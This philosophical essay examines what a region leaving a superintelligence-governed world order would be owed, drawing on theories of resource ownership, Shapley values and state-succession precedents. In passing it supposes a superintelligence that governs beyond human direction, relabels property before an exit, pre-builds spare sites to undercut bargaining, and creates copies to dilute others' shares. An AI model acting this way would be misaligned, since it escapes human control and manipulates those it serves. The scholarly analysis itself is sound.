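Risse starts from Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century jurist, who thought that God had given everyone a right to use the Earth to satisfy their needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Risse gives each person a right either to use resources and spaces to meet their basic needs, or to live in a society that doesn't deny them the opportunity to meet those needs as they could have done with the original resources. *Immigration and Equal Ownership of the Earth* contrasts this form of common ownership with Steiner's view. Under common ownership, people have a right to use the Earth's resources, but they have no right to exclude one another and no fixed share of the resources' value.

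An order that provides everyone with food, housing and medical care satisfies the second alternative. The landless group therefore couldn't demand land merely because it wanted to leave. If its members left anyway and the order stopped supplying them, they could claim enough land to support themselves, but the order could meet that claim more easily by sending food. A community that wanted to grow its own food by hand would then receive food deliveries instead of land.

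The coastal region would do better under this version, at least financially. It would not owe anything merely because its resources were worth more than average, as long as everyone else could meet their basic needs. The drawback for the region would be at its border.

In *Humanity's Collective Ownership of the Earth and Immigration*, Risse argues that a state may exclude would-be migrants only if its people already use their share of the Earth. He compares a state's population with the value of its natural resources. A state with fewer people for that value than other states is under-using its territory and ought to admit more immigrants. If it has an average or above-average number of people for its resources, it may close its border.

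With the figures above, the coast has 0.05% of the world's people but 0.1% of the world's natural resources by value, so it is under-using its territory. It would have to admit about 5 million newcomers to reach the average. Stilz would let the leavers keep out that many people to protect their self-government, but Risse's comparison has no such exception. The coast might also be under-using its territory only because the superintelligence's technology made its sunlight so valuable. Before that, its current population of 5 million might have been enough to reach the average.

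Avery Kolers and Margaret Moore object that the test favours intensive use and ignores the different ways people relate to land, because it assumes that everyone sees nature as a stock of useful things that people can trade or be compensated for. Armstrong (2015), in *Against ‘permanent sovereignty’ over natural resources*, describes the Saami as a people who might suffer under such a test. About 60,000 Saami live across Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, and they have sustained their community for more than a thousand years by herding reindeer, which takes a great deal of land. If a superintelligence began to value cold places for cooling data centres, the Saami would seem to be underusing some of the most valuable land on Earth.

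The objection is right about the Saami, but like Simmons's broad idea of use, it needs a limit to stop a small group from claiming a continent. A compromise would exclude from the calculation any land a community already depends on for its way of life. That would protect the herders' routes and the port's pasture, but not the unused moor.

### Permanent sovereignty over resources

If the region became a state under present international law, it could claim all the natural resources in its territory. Two United Nations covenants of 1966 let all peoples "freely dispose of their natural wealth and resources", a right lawyers call permanent sovereignty. Newly independent countries campaigned for this right in the 1950s and 1960s, partly to regain control of resources that colonial governments had granted to foreign companies.

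Armstrong considers four defences of the doctrine and thinks that each would justify much less:

- Nations improve their resources. But they have not improved undiscovered minerals, and foreign workers and buyers also add value, so improvement earns a nation only part of the income.
- Nations are attached to their resources. But they are attached to only a few of them, and the strongest attachments belong to smaller groups like the Saami, who often have to assert them against states.
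- States need resources to protect their citizens' basic rights. But they need only enough for that purpose, and the resources could come from somewhere else.
- Resources deteriorate if nobody in particular looks after them. But communities often manage forests and fisheries well without owning them, and rivers and fish cross borders.

None of these replies assumes that people have equal claims to the Earth. Armstrong's own proposal, in *Natural Resources*, does not require equal shares either. He would first secure the resources everyone needs for their basic rights, and would equalize the benefits beyond that only if unequal access was sustaining some other inequality, such as one of status. The landless group might appeal to this condition if the order's control of nearly all the world's energy kept the group permanently subordinate.

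The leavers would lose their automatic right to all the coast's income, but the order would be in a worse position because it claims all resources everywhere. Armstrong says the rights to visit a resource, take from it, sell it, earn from it and make rules about it can belong to different parties. He thinks spreading these rights across several institutions, some larger and some smaller than a state, would often conserve resources better. The region's fishermen could then keep the right to fish, their council could set catch limits jointly with the order, and both sides could share the income.

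Miller defends national control in *Armstrong on justice, well-being and natural resources*, a reply to Armstrong's later book. Miller argues that a nation needs only to have done more than others to increase the value of its resources, and doesn't have to show that it deserves exactly what they are worth. The people of the port could say this about the harbour, but hardly about a solar field that the superintelligence built.

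Miller also thinks that control of a productive resource, such as a stone quarry, should often go to whoever will make the best use of it. He borrows Aristotle's example of giving the best flutes to the best flute-players, since everyone gains from hearing them. He doesn't offer this as a complete theory, and he accepts that need or equality may matter more for other resources. But where the principle applies, it would give control to a superintelligence, which would make the best use of each resource. Miller counts maintenance and conservation as uses too, which might preserve the claim to the pasture, though a superintelligence could be better at those as well.

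### Control without the whole income

Dietrich asks why a people's right to govern itself should give it any claim to the resources in its area. Ownership can't justify the claim, because nobody has worked on an untouched river or an undiscovered mineral. The need for real choices can't justify it either. A people needs some income to have such choices, but two peoples could live off each other's resources and govern themselves as well as before. Many resource-rich countries have also suffered from corruption and conflict over the revenue.

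Dietrich accepts the view that a people must be able to decide what happens on its territory. If a foreign company could decide to mine coal there, a majority vote to turn the area into a nature reserve would have no effect. This would wrong the people even if they could still decide many other things, just as forcing a treatment on a patient wrongs her even if she makes every other decision in her life. Self-government therefore requires control of local resources, within limits that protect outsiders from harm. It does not require keeping all the income from them, so he thinks it is compatible with a global tax.

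He applies this distinction to secession. A legitimate new state would control the resources within its borders, but the rest of the old country would have a claim to part of the revenue from any mine or oil field it had helped to develop. This claim would normally shrink as the new state paid for repairs and new equipment. It would not cover resources that nobody had developed before the split, even if the rest of the country had hoped to profit from them, because a group with a right to leave does not wrong others merely by leaving when they expected it to stay.

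In the coastal region, the leavers could decide whether to keep the solar field running. If they did, the order could claim most of the revenue at first because it had made nearly all the investment. Its share would fall as the leavers replaced the panels. The order would have no such claim to the copper under the pasture, although Steiner's fund would still charge the leavers for holding it.

The leavers would also owe the order nothing for lost revenue if they stopped using the sunlight. Dietrich's reasons are that a duty to compensate could force the new state to keep extracting, and that existing states don't compensate taxpayers when they change their energy policies. This exemption would help opponents of AI more than anything in Steiner's theory. But if hospitals across the border depended on the solar field, switching it off overnight could kill patients. Dietrich thinks that failing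 to supply something harms outsiders only if there was a duty to supply it. A duty to give the hospitals time to find another source seems reasonable, and it would still let the leavers close the field.

### Paying for population growth

All of this assumes that someone can count the claimants. Steiner's fund pays each person equally, so a group can increase its total income by adding members. If the remaining order doubled its population while rents stayed the same, each share would fall to about $50,000. The region's net payment would rise from $500 billion to about $750 billion, even though nothing in the region had changed.

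Digital people would make this much faster. If the superintelligence created 90 billion of them and each had a claim, the share would fall to $10,000. The region would then owe $950 billion, but it would never owe more than the $1 trillion its resources rent for, however many copies the superintelligence made. The landless group's income would fall from $10 billion to $1 billion, and with more copies it could shrink almost to nothing. Copying would therefore do the most harm to people who depend entirely on their shares.

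The leavers could also copy people. If digital residents counted as population under Risse's test, the leavers could avoid having to admit migrants by running 5 million of them in the data centre. Leavers who rejected AI could not do this without making half of their country's population digital.

Miller objects to Simmons's fair shares on the ground that a state should bear the consequences of its own population growth. His objection suggests a remedy, in which the exit settlement could fix each side's portion of the fund according to its population on the day of the split. The order would then have to divide its portion among however many people it later created, and the leavers would have to do the same if they had large families.

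Miller (2008), in *National responsibility and global justice*, sets two limits on holding nations responsible for their decisions. First, everyone keeps a claim to a basic minimum of human rights. If the order created so many people that some fell below this minimum, the leavers might have to help them. Second, a nation's responsibility depends partly on whether it has political control over what happens to it. If the superintelligence set population policy by itself, the other residents of the order would bear the consequences of a decision they had no part in.

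Children have no part in such decisions under any government. Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, sees a similar problem with making countries pay for historic emissions, since most of the emitters are dead and their descendants would bear the cost. In a passage Miller quotes, Armstrong objects to giving people equal prospects only at the start of adulthood, because one bad decision soon afterwards could spoil the rest of their lives. Fixed shares are harder to defend than equal prospects at adulthood, because the person with the smaller share would not have made the bad decision.

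Egalitarians often want everyone to share the costs of children, through measures such as the parental leave and publicly funded schools that Olsaretti cites in *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents’ Responsibility for the Costs of Children*. But people who pay for their neighbours' schools usually have a vote on how much to spend, and may later draw a pension that those pupils' taxes support. The leavers would have no vote on the order's population growth and might not benefit from it. That is a fairly good reason to treat population growth across a border differently, provided nobody falls below the minimum.

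### Copies of one person

In a 2026 online discussion about sharing out space, one participant objected that people could break any future system of shares by cloning themselves, or by having many children and secretly shaping them to want the same things. The proposer replied that a person's clones could count as part of the same claimant, and that forcibly shaping children who were not clones would violate their rights.

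Counting identical copies as one claimant would remove the reward for making a billion of them just before a count. But the order could easily evade this rule by altering each copy slightly or designing new minds from scratch. Somebody would have to decide how different two minds must be to count separately, and the superintelligence might be the only one able to compare them.

The rule would also be unfair to the copies. Suppose a company made a million copies of an engineer twenty years ago. The copies have since worked in different places and made different friends, and all of them now want to leave the order. If they counted as one claimant, they would receive $100,000 a year in total, or ten cents each. None of them chose to become one of a million. Identical twins count as two people even though they share their genes. The copies also share memories of an earlier life, but each has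 since had twenty years of its own.

Fixed portions would deal with copying better, because nobody would have to decide who was a copy of whom. If the order added a billion digital people, each would count as a full person, and shares within the order would fall from $100,000 to about $91,000, while the leavers would still get $100,000. Steiner could not accept this, because he gives everyone an equal claim regardless of who created them. But strictly equal shares would let the superintelligence take most of the landless group's income by making more people.

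## Who is owed the wealth a superintelligence produces

Equal claims to natural resources cover only a small part of the wealth in dispute. At the rent assumed earlier, unimproved resources account for 5% of the world's yearly output. Most of the rest comes from what the superintelligence does with them.

Locke also attributes little value to nature. In section 40 of the *Second Treatise*, he estimates that labour makes nine tenths of the value of the earth's useful products, and in most cases ninety-nine hundredths. He compares an acre sown with wheat to an unfarmed acre of the same land. The estimate helps him explain how one person's work could outweigh everyone else's claim to land that God gave to all in common, since a farmer takes very little from anyone if the land was worth very little before he arrived.

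Locke argued that labour accounts for ninety-nine hundredths of the value of most products of the land, and he meant this to secure a farmer's title to his field. On the coast, machines now do most of the work. If labour earns that share and machines do the labour, the same argument seems to leave the people of the coast with almost nothing.

### Whose labour is a machine's?

Locke says in section 28 that "the Grass my Horse has bit; the Turfs my Servant has cut" become his property, like ore he has dug himself. He owns the horse, and the servant works for him, so he counts their labour as his own. If an AI is a tool like the horse, its owners have a claim to whatever it makes.

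In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and spread ownership around the world by selling shares to investors, pension funds and governments, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. His reasons are mostly practical: property law already exists, and foreign powers that own part of a company have less reason to fight it. He doesn't try to show that shareholders deserve the profits.

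Leavers who owned shares could keep them, as foreign investors do. But the region's income would then depend on what its people had bought, and people in a fishing port may own little besides their homes. Trammell and Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that 42% of Americans owned no stocks in 2022, and that real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population. They think a cheap house is about the worst kind of capital to hold during automation, because it plays no part in making computers, robots or energy. A family that owned only its house would still have somewhere to live, but it would have no claim to the data centre's profits.

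Treating the AI as a tool also assumes that somebody controls it. A farmer can direct his horse, but nobody gives orders to a superintelligence that makes the law, including the company law that protects its shareholders. If people can't direct its work, it is hard to see how the work is theirs in Locke's sense.

The superintelligence might instead own what it makes. Locke thought that people own themselves, but he had no reason to ask whether a machine does. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue on different grounds that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage, as corporations can. At present, companies own AI systems and can switch them off or take anything they earn.

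Salib and Goldstein model conflict between humans and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if both hold back, but a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000, so both attack. Trade can make peace the better choice. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side and they can keep trading indefinitely, each will have gained more than 5,000 after 1,667 exchanges, which is more than it could get by attacking.

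This argument is about human safety, and it doesn't show that an AI deserves the wealth it produces. It also concerns AIs that people could still threaten. A superintelligence that already governs has little to fear from its former owners, so the argument gives hardly any reason to assign it the coast's $30 trillion.

If the superintelligence did hold property, it could rent its site from the region and keep the rest of the wealth it produces. It might also hire people. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI short of chips could gain by paying people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better itself, because people don't need chips to live. But people do need energy, so an AI short of energy would rather do the work itself. Wages could therefore be an unreliable source of income for residents of a coast where much of the value comes from a solar field.

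The superintelligence might instead hold the wealth it produces in trust for everyone. A trustee controls property but has to use it for other people's benefit, so a superintelligence could run the whole economy without owning any of it. If all 10 billion people are equal beneficiaries, each has a claim to the same amount.

Bostrom considers an AI project run by the United Nations. He accepts that it would include more people than share ownership would, but doubts that those who now hold power and money would agree to it. That doubt is about whether anyone would set up such a project, so it matters less once a worldwide order exists. The trust would still need a justification. If a company built the superintelligence with its own money, the trust's supporters would have to explain why the product belongs to humanity.

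The best explanation for why everyone is owed a share is probably that a superintelligence's output rests on knowledge that everyone has inherited. An early form of this argument appears in section 43 of Locke's Second Treatise, which counts the work of those who broke in the oxen, dug the iron and felled the timber for the plough as part of a loaf of bread, along with the work of the ploughman, the reaper, the thresher and the baker. By extension, a superintelligence's product contains the work of the people who wrote the books it learned from and of those who developed the mathematics behind it. Most of them are dead and nobody could trace all their heirs, so the simplest view is that everyone inherits equally.

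One objection is that Locke's ironworker presumably sold his iron to the ploughmaker, so he has no further claim to the bread. And people who published a proof for anyone to use gave it away, so the user doesn't obviously owe their heirs anything.

Nozick (1974) raises another objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagines a medical researcher who makes a new drug from chemicals anyone can obtain and sells it only on his own terms. The researcher wrongs nobody, because others can still get the same chemicals. Knowledge is even easier to share, because a superintelligence that learns from a book leaves the book for everyone else.

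Nozick thinks patents should expire because someone else would probably have made the same invention later. A patent should therefore last roughly as long as independent discovery would have taken. If human scientists would have needed forty years to find one of the superintelligence's vaccines, the order could charge the leavers for that vaccine for forty years and would then have to let them copy it. The leavers could use more and more discoveries over time, but they would get no share of the order's income.

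Nozick also says that his limit on property doesn't cover losses from competition. That exception is easier to accept for a second bakery in a town than for a single competitor that replaces nearly every worker on Earth by using what those workers and their ancestors wrote down. The inheritance argument seems to hold for this reason, although it doesn't establish how much of the product comes from old knowledge and how much from new chips.

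None of these answers entitles the 5 million leavers to the region's income just because the data centre is on their coast. The shareholders and the heirs to human knowledge could live anywhere. To base a claim on place, the leavers have to show what the place contributes.

### Five sizes for the coast's claim

The region's claim could range from $0.1 trillion to $30 trillion a year, depending on the measure. Two of the five measures below use the Shapley value, which divides a joint product according to what each party adds.

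| Measure | Region's claim per year | Per leaver |
|---|---|---|
| What the region would produce without AI | $0.1 trillion | $20,000 |
| Shapley value, if the site is easy to replace | $0.2 trillion | $40,000 |
| Equal share of world product | $10 trillion | $2 million |
| Shapley value, if the site is irreplaceable | $15.05 trillion | $3.01 million |
| Everything the region produces | $30 trillion | $6 million |

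The product without AI best fits Locke's idea that people own what their labour makes. Simmons and Miller also tie people's claims to what they have done with their land, which here gives little support for a larger sum. But $0.1 trillion assumes that nothing else would have changed. If the superintelligence had never come and the region had grown by 2% a year for thirty years, it would now produce about $0.18 trillion. The region might also produce less than $0.1 trillion in its first year without AI if nobody there has repaired a fishing boat for thirty years.

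If the world's output of $20,000 trillion a year were divided equally among 10 billion people, each would receive $2 million, and the leavers would receive $10 trillion in total. An equal share fits the view that the superintelligence is a trustee for everyone, and the view that everyone inherits the knowledge behind it. Steiner's fund would distribute less, because it shares out only the value of unimproved nature. Since an equal share doesn't depend on where anyone lives, a landless group of 100,000 would have a claim to $200 billion a year.

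To claim the whole $30 trillion, the leavers would have to show that governing a territory means owning whatever anyone produces there. None of the four theories of territory supports this. Even Nine, who credits a group with the value its just institutions add, thinks this earns the group jurisdiction rather than ownership. Countries today don't own everything produced in their territory either. A foreign-owned factory's output counts towards the host country's GDP, but its profits can go to shareholders abroad.

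Hosting 1% of the world's compute also does not give the region a claim to 1% of the world's product. That would be $200 trillion, nearly seven times what the region produces. To support such a claim, the region would need evidence that the data centre creates most of its value elsewhere, for example by designing medicines made in factories there.

### What the site adds

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1951 as a way to divide what a group produces. If the parties join a project one at a time, each party's share is the amount the total rises when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining. The average is needed because what a party adds can depend on who has already joined. The shares always add up to the whole product, and a party that never adds anything gets nothing.

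Here the parties are the region and the superintelligence. Together they produce $30 trillion a year, and the region alone would produce $0.1 trillion. Suppose first that the superintelligence could produce none of the $30 trillion without this site:

- If the region joins first, it adds $0.1 trillion. The superintelligence then adds the other $29.9 trillion.
- If the superintelligence joins first, it adds nothing. The region then adds the whole $30 trillion.

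The region's average is half of $30.1 trillion, or $15.05 trillion. The superintelligence's part is the remaining $14.95 trillion.

Now suppose the superintelligence could produce $29.7 trillion with the same equipment somewhere else. If the region joins first, it still adds $0.1 trillion. If it joins second, it adds only $0.3 trillion, which brings the total to $30 trillion. The region's average falls to $0.2 trillion, and the superintelligence's share rises to $29.8 trillion, over 99% of the total.

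In general, the region's share is half of (0.1 + 30 − E), where E is what the superintelligence could produce elsewhere, in trillions of dollars a year. Every extra trillion it could produce elsewhere costs the region half a trillion. Once E passes $10.1 trillion, the region would do better with an equal share of world product. The site is probably fairly easy to replace, given the $1 trillion rent assumed earlier for the coast's natural resources. If moving would cost the superintelligence $1 trillion a year, E would be $29 trillion and the region's share $0.55 trillion.

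Replaceability matters so much because it determines what each side would lose without a deal. The region wouldn't accept less than the $0.1 trillion it could produce by itself, and the superintelligence wouldn't pay more than it would lose by moving. If the site is irreplaceable, any payment between $0.1 trillion and $30 trillion leaves both sides at least as well off as having no deal. If the site is easy to replace, the range is only $0.1 trillion to $0.3 trillion. The Shapley value is the midpoint in both cases. A tax on the data centre would have the same ceiling, since the superintelligence would move if the tax exceeded the cost of moving.

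Rival sites can have the same effect even if each is excellent. Suppose two coasts are equally good and the superintelligence needs only one. Ignoring the small sum each could produce alone, a coast now adds $30 trillion only if the superintelligence joins first and that coast joins second. This happens in one of the six possible orders, so each coast's share is $5 trillion. With ten such coasts, each would get about $0.27 trillion.

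The coastal region is probably closer to the replaceable case, because 99% of the world's compute is already somewhere else. Replacing the other 1% might take time, though. If it took three years, the region's share would be $15.05 trillion in each of those years and $0.2 trillion a year afterwards.

The order could also deliberately make the site replaceable by building a spare data centre before the exit talks began, much as an employer might train replacements before negotiating wages. To prevent this, the settlement could set the day the leavers first asked to go as the date for measuring replaceability. But a superintelligence might expect the request years in advance, which would give the order time to build the spare first.

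The Shapley value is flawed as a standard of justice because it gives the people of the coast 75 times as much in one case as in the other, though they have done the same things in both. By this reasoning, a nurse would deserve less whenever another nurse qualified. The Shapley value is better suited to splitting gains between two parties that already have sound claims to what they contribute. The leavers' claim to what the site contributes is incomplete, because they didn't make the sunlight or the cold seawater.

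It also does not cover who should receive the superintelligence's part. That part goes to the AI's owners if the AI is a tool, and to everyone if it is a trustee. If it is a trustee, the leavers could claim a payment for the site as well as their share of what the superintelligence adds around the world. They could not add that payment to a full $10 trillion, because an equal share of world product already includes what every site contributes.

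### Enough for a viable independent life

Under a different standard, based on need, the leavers might claim enough to live independently, however much anyone else has. Several of the theories support something like this. Stilz wants both states to be viable after a secession, Risse would give everyone an opportunity to meet basic needs, and Miller would protect a basic minimum.

The region managed on $20,000 a person before the superintelligence came, so that was presumably enough then, but it might not be enough afterwards. The leavers may need to retrain doctors and engineers, and to buy medicines from an economy far richer than theirs. The replaceable site's $40,000 a person would be twice the old income and could well cover this, at least for a population of 5 million. A group of 20,000 would probably need more per person, since even a small country needs a hospital, a court and a harbour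 wall.

Money may be the wrong measure of what people who reject AI are owed. They might have more use for seeds, hand tools, and teachers who know how to sail without navigation software. The order could supply these for a tiny fraction of what the region now produces. The need would also shrink as the new country learned to support itself, so a standard based on need justifies generous help at the start better than permanent payments.

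Nozick might require even less. His version of the Lockean proviso says that people can't acquire permanent property in an unowned thing if doing so makes others, who can no longer use it, worse off. He admits that the baseline for judging whether they are worse off needs more investigation than he can give it. But he says it is very low compared with what a society with private property can produce, so he expects owners to breach the proviso only in a catastrophe or something like a desert-island case.

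If the baseline is life on unowned land without private property, $20,000 a person may already be far above it. If it is instead life on the coast just before the superintelligence arrived, the leavers would need at least $20,000 each. Nothing in Nozick's account supports a baseline as high as what they would have had by staying, though they might prefer that comparison.

Even with a low baseline, Nozick's proviso could protect people who leave the order from having nowhere to go. In one of his examples, the owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked castaway off it as a trespasser. A worldwide order that owned all the land would be in the same position toward people who left it. Buying the land would not exempt the order from the proviso, because Nozick says that if nobody may appropriate all the drinkable water in the world, nobody may buy all of it either.

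This protection covers places and resources that the order has taken out of general use. It wouldn't cover the superintelligence's inventions, which resemble the researcher's drug. An order that refused to let anyone live by the sea would have to make room or pay compensation, but it wouldn't have to compensate anyone for refusing to design a new medicine. Philosophers who find this too harsh could adopt a stricter proviso, such as the one Wendt proposed in 2018, which Mack (2026) mentions in *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*.

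Nozick also discusses the French socialist Charles Fourier, who wanted society to guarantee everyone a minimum income as compensation for liberties that civilization had taken away, such as hunting and pasturing animals freely. Nozick replies that compensation is due only to people for whom civilization has been a net loss. Some leavers might say that life under AI had been a net loss for them, even if it had made them rich, because they had lost work they were proud of and any say in how their town was run. Judged by income alone, they would have gained. It seems fairer to give their own judgment some weight, because they are giving up most of that income to leave.

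### Existing wealth and future output

The leavers might claim part of the wealth the order has already accumulated or part of what it produces after they leave. A partner who leaves a law firm normally takes her share of its capital but has no claim to fees that her former colleagues earn ten years later. By analogy, the leavers could claim a share of the wealth that existed when they left, because they belonged to the society that produced it.

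The analogy works because the departing partner can still earn a living. Trammell and Patel expect that to change, because they think AI and robots will eventually replace all labour. Owners of capital have historically received between 20% and 40% of income in developed countries, and workers most of the rest. Once robots can do all the work, the owners' share would rise towards 100%.

Poor countries have caught up with rich ones by employing their underused workers more productively, and this would stop working too. Trammell and Patel expect countries' relative incomes to stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they started with. They make a partial exception for countries rich in resources that an automated economy needs, and mention the Gulf states, where American firms are building data centres.

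The future income of leavers who want to keep using AI would depend largely on how existing wealth is divided. If they left with a hundredth as much capital per person as the order has, their grandchildren might still have about a hundredth as much income per person. They could expect more if the coast's sunlight remained valuable.

Leavers who reject AI would be less exposed, because their economy would still need labour. They would be much poorer than those who stayed, but a young person could earn a living, for example by building boats.

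The four answers about ownership also treat future output differently. Shareholders can claim future profits for as long as they keep their shares. Beneficiaries of a trust keep their claim after leaving only if the trust is for all human beings, not just the order's members. Under the inheritance argument, the leavers have a strong claim to knowledge that existed when they left. Their claim to later discoveries is weaker, since more and more of those discoveries would come from research done after they left.

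### A dividend after leaving

The leavers could take their wealth as a single payment or a yearly dividend. At a 5% return, a payment of $200 trillion would produce $10 trillion a year indefinitely. That payment is huge for 5 million people, but it is only 1% of what the world produces in a year. Producing the replaceable site's $0.2 trillion a year would require $4 trillion. If a share of world product is the right measure, a fixed payment could soon fall behind. If world product doubled while the leavers' share stayed at 0.05%, a dividend would rise to $20 trillion a year, but the income from the original payment would stay at $10 trillion.

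In Nozick's best-known argument, which Mack explains in *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play. Whatever distribution of money seemed just beforehand, Chamberlain now has an extra $250,000, and the state can restore that distribution only by interfering with what people freely did with their own money. A dividend that kept everyone's income equal would require this kind of interference every year.

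But Mack also notes Steiner's reply that this argument has force only against a pattern that someone keeps enforcing, not against a one-time, initial assignment of holdings. An exit settlement could be close to such an assignment if the order paid the leavers an equal share once and each side then kept whatever it made. Nozick would still object if the money already belonged to people who had acquired it justly. He would have less to object to if the order held it in trust, or if nobody had a good title to it.

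A group can leave the order and still collect a dividend from it. Leaving an order's authority doesn't mean giving up property there, and many people today receive pensions or dividends from countries whose laws they no longer live under. But the group's claim depends on why the dividend is paid. Rent for the solar field or income from shares is payment for something the leavers still own, whereas people who have rejected membership can hardly insist on welfare payments that the order makes to its own members.

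Shares can also carry votes, so if a company owned the superintelligence, leavers who kept ordinary shares would be helping to run a government whose authority they had rejected. Bostrom suggests avoiding this by partly separating rights to profit from rights to control, for example by giving some shares one vote and others a thousand. The leavers could accept shares with no votes, but they would then have no say if the company decided to stop paying dividends.

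Relying on the superintelligence to pay would be a bigger problem. If the region earned $20,000 a person by itself and received $2 million a person from the order it had left, 99% of its income would come from that order. Even if the order made no threats, the new parliament would probably consider the risk of late payments before passing a law that the superintelligence might dislike.

Salib and Goldstein's work helps explain when such payments would be reliable. They argue that humans and AIs can't make an enforceable promise not to destroy each other, since after a breach there might be no court left to hear the case. Small exchanges are more reliable because each side gains from the next one. They also doubt promises of one-way transfers, because the side that pays would be better off breaking them.

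A yearly dividend is paid in small amounts, but it is still a transfer unless the leavers provide something in return. Rent is therefore a safer source of income than an equal share of world product, at least while the superintelligence wants the site. If the superintelligence could easily move elsewhere, the rent would be low and it could stop paying with little loss. A single payment before the handover would let the leavers check that they had the money before they gave anything up, but it couldn't protect them if the order later took the money back.

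The generation that receives a single payment could spend it all. Children born on the coast thirty years later would have had no say in that, and if the region still used AI, they might have no way to earn a similar sum. A national fund could reduce this risk by investing the payment and spending only the income. It would have to invest much of the money in the remaining order, because nearly all the world's productive assets would be there. Leavers who didn't want to depend on the order would have to invest in their own boats, farms and schools instead, and accept a much lower return.

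## Dividing power plants, data centres, AI models and debts

The two sides could agree on how much the leavers are owed and still disagree about who keeps a solar field. States that break up have had similar disputes over railways, embassies and gold. The law of state succession provides rules for settling them.

### The 1983 convention

The main treaty on the subject is in the Centre for International Law's *1983 Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of State Property* (1983). Article 17 covers a region that separates from a state and forms a new one. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, it divides the old state's property as follows:

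- Land, buildings and other immovable property go to the new state if they are on its territory.
- Movable property goes to the new state if it was connected with what the old state did in respect of that territory, as a local fire engine would be.
- The new state gets an "equitable proportion" of the other movable property.

The new state doesn't normally pay for any of this, although the article doesn't rule out claims to equitable compensation. Under article 40, it also takes on an equitable share of the old state's debts, which depends partly on the property it receives in connection with those debts. A region that keeps a harbour should therefore expect to take over much of the loan that paid for it.

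Former colonies get better terms under articles 15 and 38. A newly independent colony receives part of any movable property it helped to create, even if that property was used elsewhere, and takes on no debt unless it agrees to.

The 1983 Vienna Convention on succession to state property has never come into force. It needs fifteen parties and had seven in March 2026, according to the Centre for International Law. The United States, Britain, France and West Germany were among the states that voted against it (*United Nations Conference on Succession of States in Respect of State Property*, 1983). Anthony Aust, a former British diplomat, blames its reliance on equity, which he says makes the rules too vague to apply to particular cases (*Vienna Convention on Succession of States in Respect of State Property, Archives*, a 2009 note for the United Nations).

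### Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia and Sudan

Czechoslovakia used a more precise formula. The constitutional act on dividing its property, the Zbierka zákonov's *Ústavný zákon o delení majetku Českej a Slovenskej Federatívnej Republiky* (1992), gave land and buildings, along with their movable accessories, to the republic where they were located. The Czech Republic got two thirds of almost everything else and Slovakia one third, roughly in line with their populations. Loans were mostly split the same way.

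The act made exceptions for property that would have been damaged if divided by the formula. If an asset worked only as a whole, the republics could agree to keep it intact and decide how each would use it. They had to negotiate separately over the transit gas pipeline and Czechoslovak Airlines.

Even this friendly separation left disputes that lasted until 1999, according to Czech Leaders' *Whose are the trains*. For example, the two-to-one ratio did not account for the denser Czech railway network. SME's *Czech Slovak republics on way to settle disputes* reports that the Czech National Bank was holding 15 tonnes of Slovak gold until the two countries settled their claims.

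Yugoslavia's successor states took almost ten years to reach a settlement, mainly because the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro) claimed to be the old state under the same name. The United Nations' *Agreement on Succession Issues* (2001) gave each of the five states the federal land and buildings on its territory. Each also kept most of the federal movable property that was there on the day it declared independence. Nobody valued this property or paid for it. The states divided assets held abroad by percentages, which varied with the type of asset:

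| Successor state | Gold and shares at the Bank for International Settlements | Other foreign financial assets | Embassies and consulates, by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 13.20% | 15.5% | 15% |
| Croatia | 28.49% | 23% | 23.5% |
| Macedonia | 5.40% | 7.5% | 8% |
| Slovenia | 16.39% | 16% | 14% |
| Federal Republic of Yugoslavia | 36.52% | 38% | 39.5% |

The first column follows an International Monetary Fund formula. Bosnia and Macedonia did better in the other two columns than they would have under that formula. Aust says that equity was of little practical help to the negotiators, who mostly relied on horse-trading.

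The disputes continued after the states signed the agreement. Skrk, Polak Petric and Rakovec (2015), in *The Agreement on Succession Issues and Some Dilemmas Regarding Its Implementation*, report that people who had deposited foreign currency in Yugoslav banks were still waiting for a settlement more than two decades after the break-up. Most of the agreement's methods for resolving disputes require every state's consent, so one state can block progress.

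South Sudan's independence in 2011 shows what can go wrong when assets that depend on each other are divided by location. The new state had about three quarters of the old country's oil production, while Sudan kept the refineries and the pipelines to the Red Sea. The two countries couldn't agree on a fee for using the pipelines, and in January 2012 South Sudan shut down its wells, although oil provided nearly all of its government's revenue. Later that year they agreed that South Sudan would pay roughly $9 to $11 a barrel, plus about $3 billion to help Sudan adjust. Sudan provisionally kept all the foreign debt, in the hope that creditors would forgive much of it.

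### The solar field and the grid

If the order owns the solar field, the leavers get it under all three sets of rules because it is fixed to their land, and they would not normally owe anything for it. Dietrich's view is less generous to the leavers, because the investor would get most of the revenue at first.

The order might avoid this result by changing who owns the field. The convention covers only property that belonged to the old state under that state's own law, so a superintelligence that makes the law could transfer the field to a company the year before the exit. Yugoslavia's constitution created a related problem by saying that society as a whole owned public property, which Aust thinks gave the negotiators more scope for delay. The 2001 agreement let each state decide whether property on its territory had been federal. With that power, the leavers could stop the order from relabelling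 the field, but they could also seize a company's factory by calling it public. An independent arbitrator would be better, though the two sides might not find one if the order is worldwide.

The grid would divide at the border. The leavers would get the pylons and substations on the coast, and the order would keep every line outside the region. If the region exported most of its electricity, it would depend on the order's lines to reach its customers, as South Sudan depended on Sudan's pipelines to export its oil. The order would have less to lose from a shutdown than Sudan did, since the region produces only 0.15% of world product.

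The leavers would have one advantage over South Sudan, which had no working refinery for its oil. They could use electricity straight from the field to heat their homes and run the port, even if the order closed every cable. A long contract for the cables, signed before the exit, would still be useful because it could set the transmission fee by a formula, so that neither side had to accept the other's price to avoid a blackout.

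### Chips that can leave before the leavers do

The data centre building is immovable and goes to the leavers, but most of the data centre's value is in its chips. Suppose the order owns all the world's chips, and this data centre does 3% of its work for the coast's own hospitals, water system and courts, and the rest for people elsewhere.

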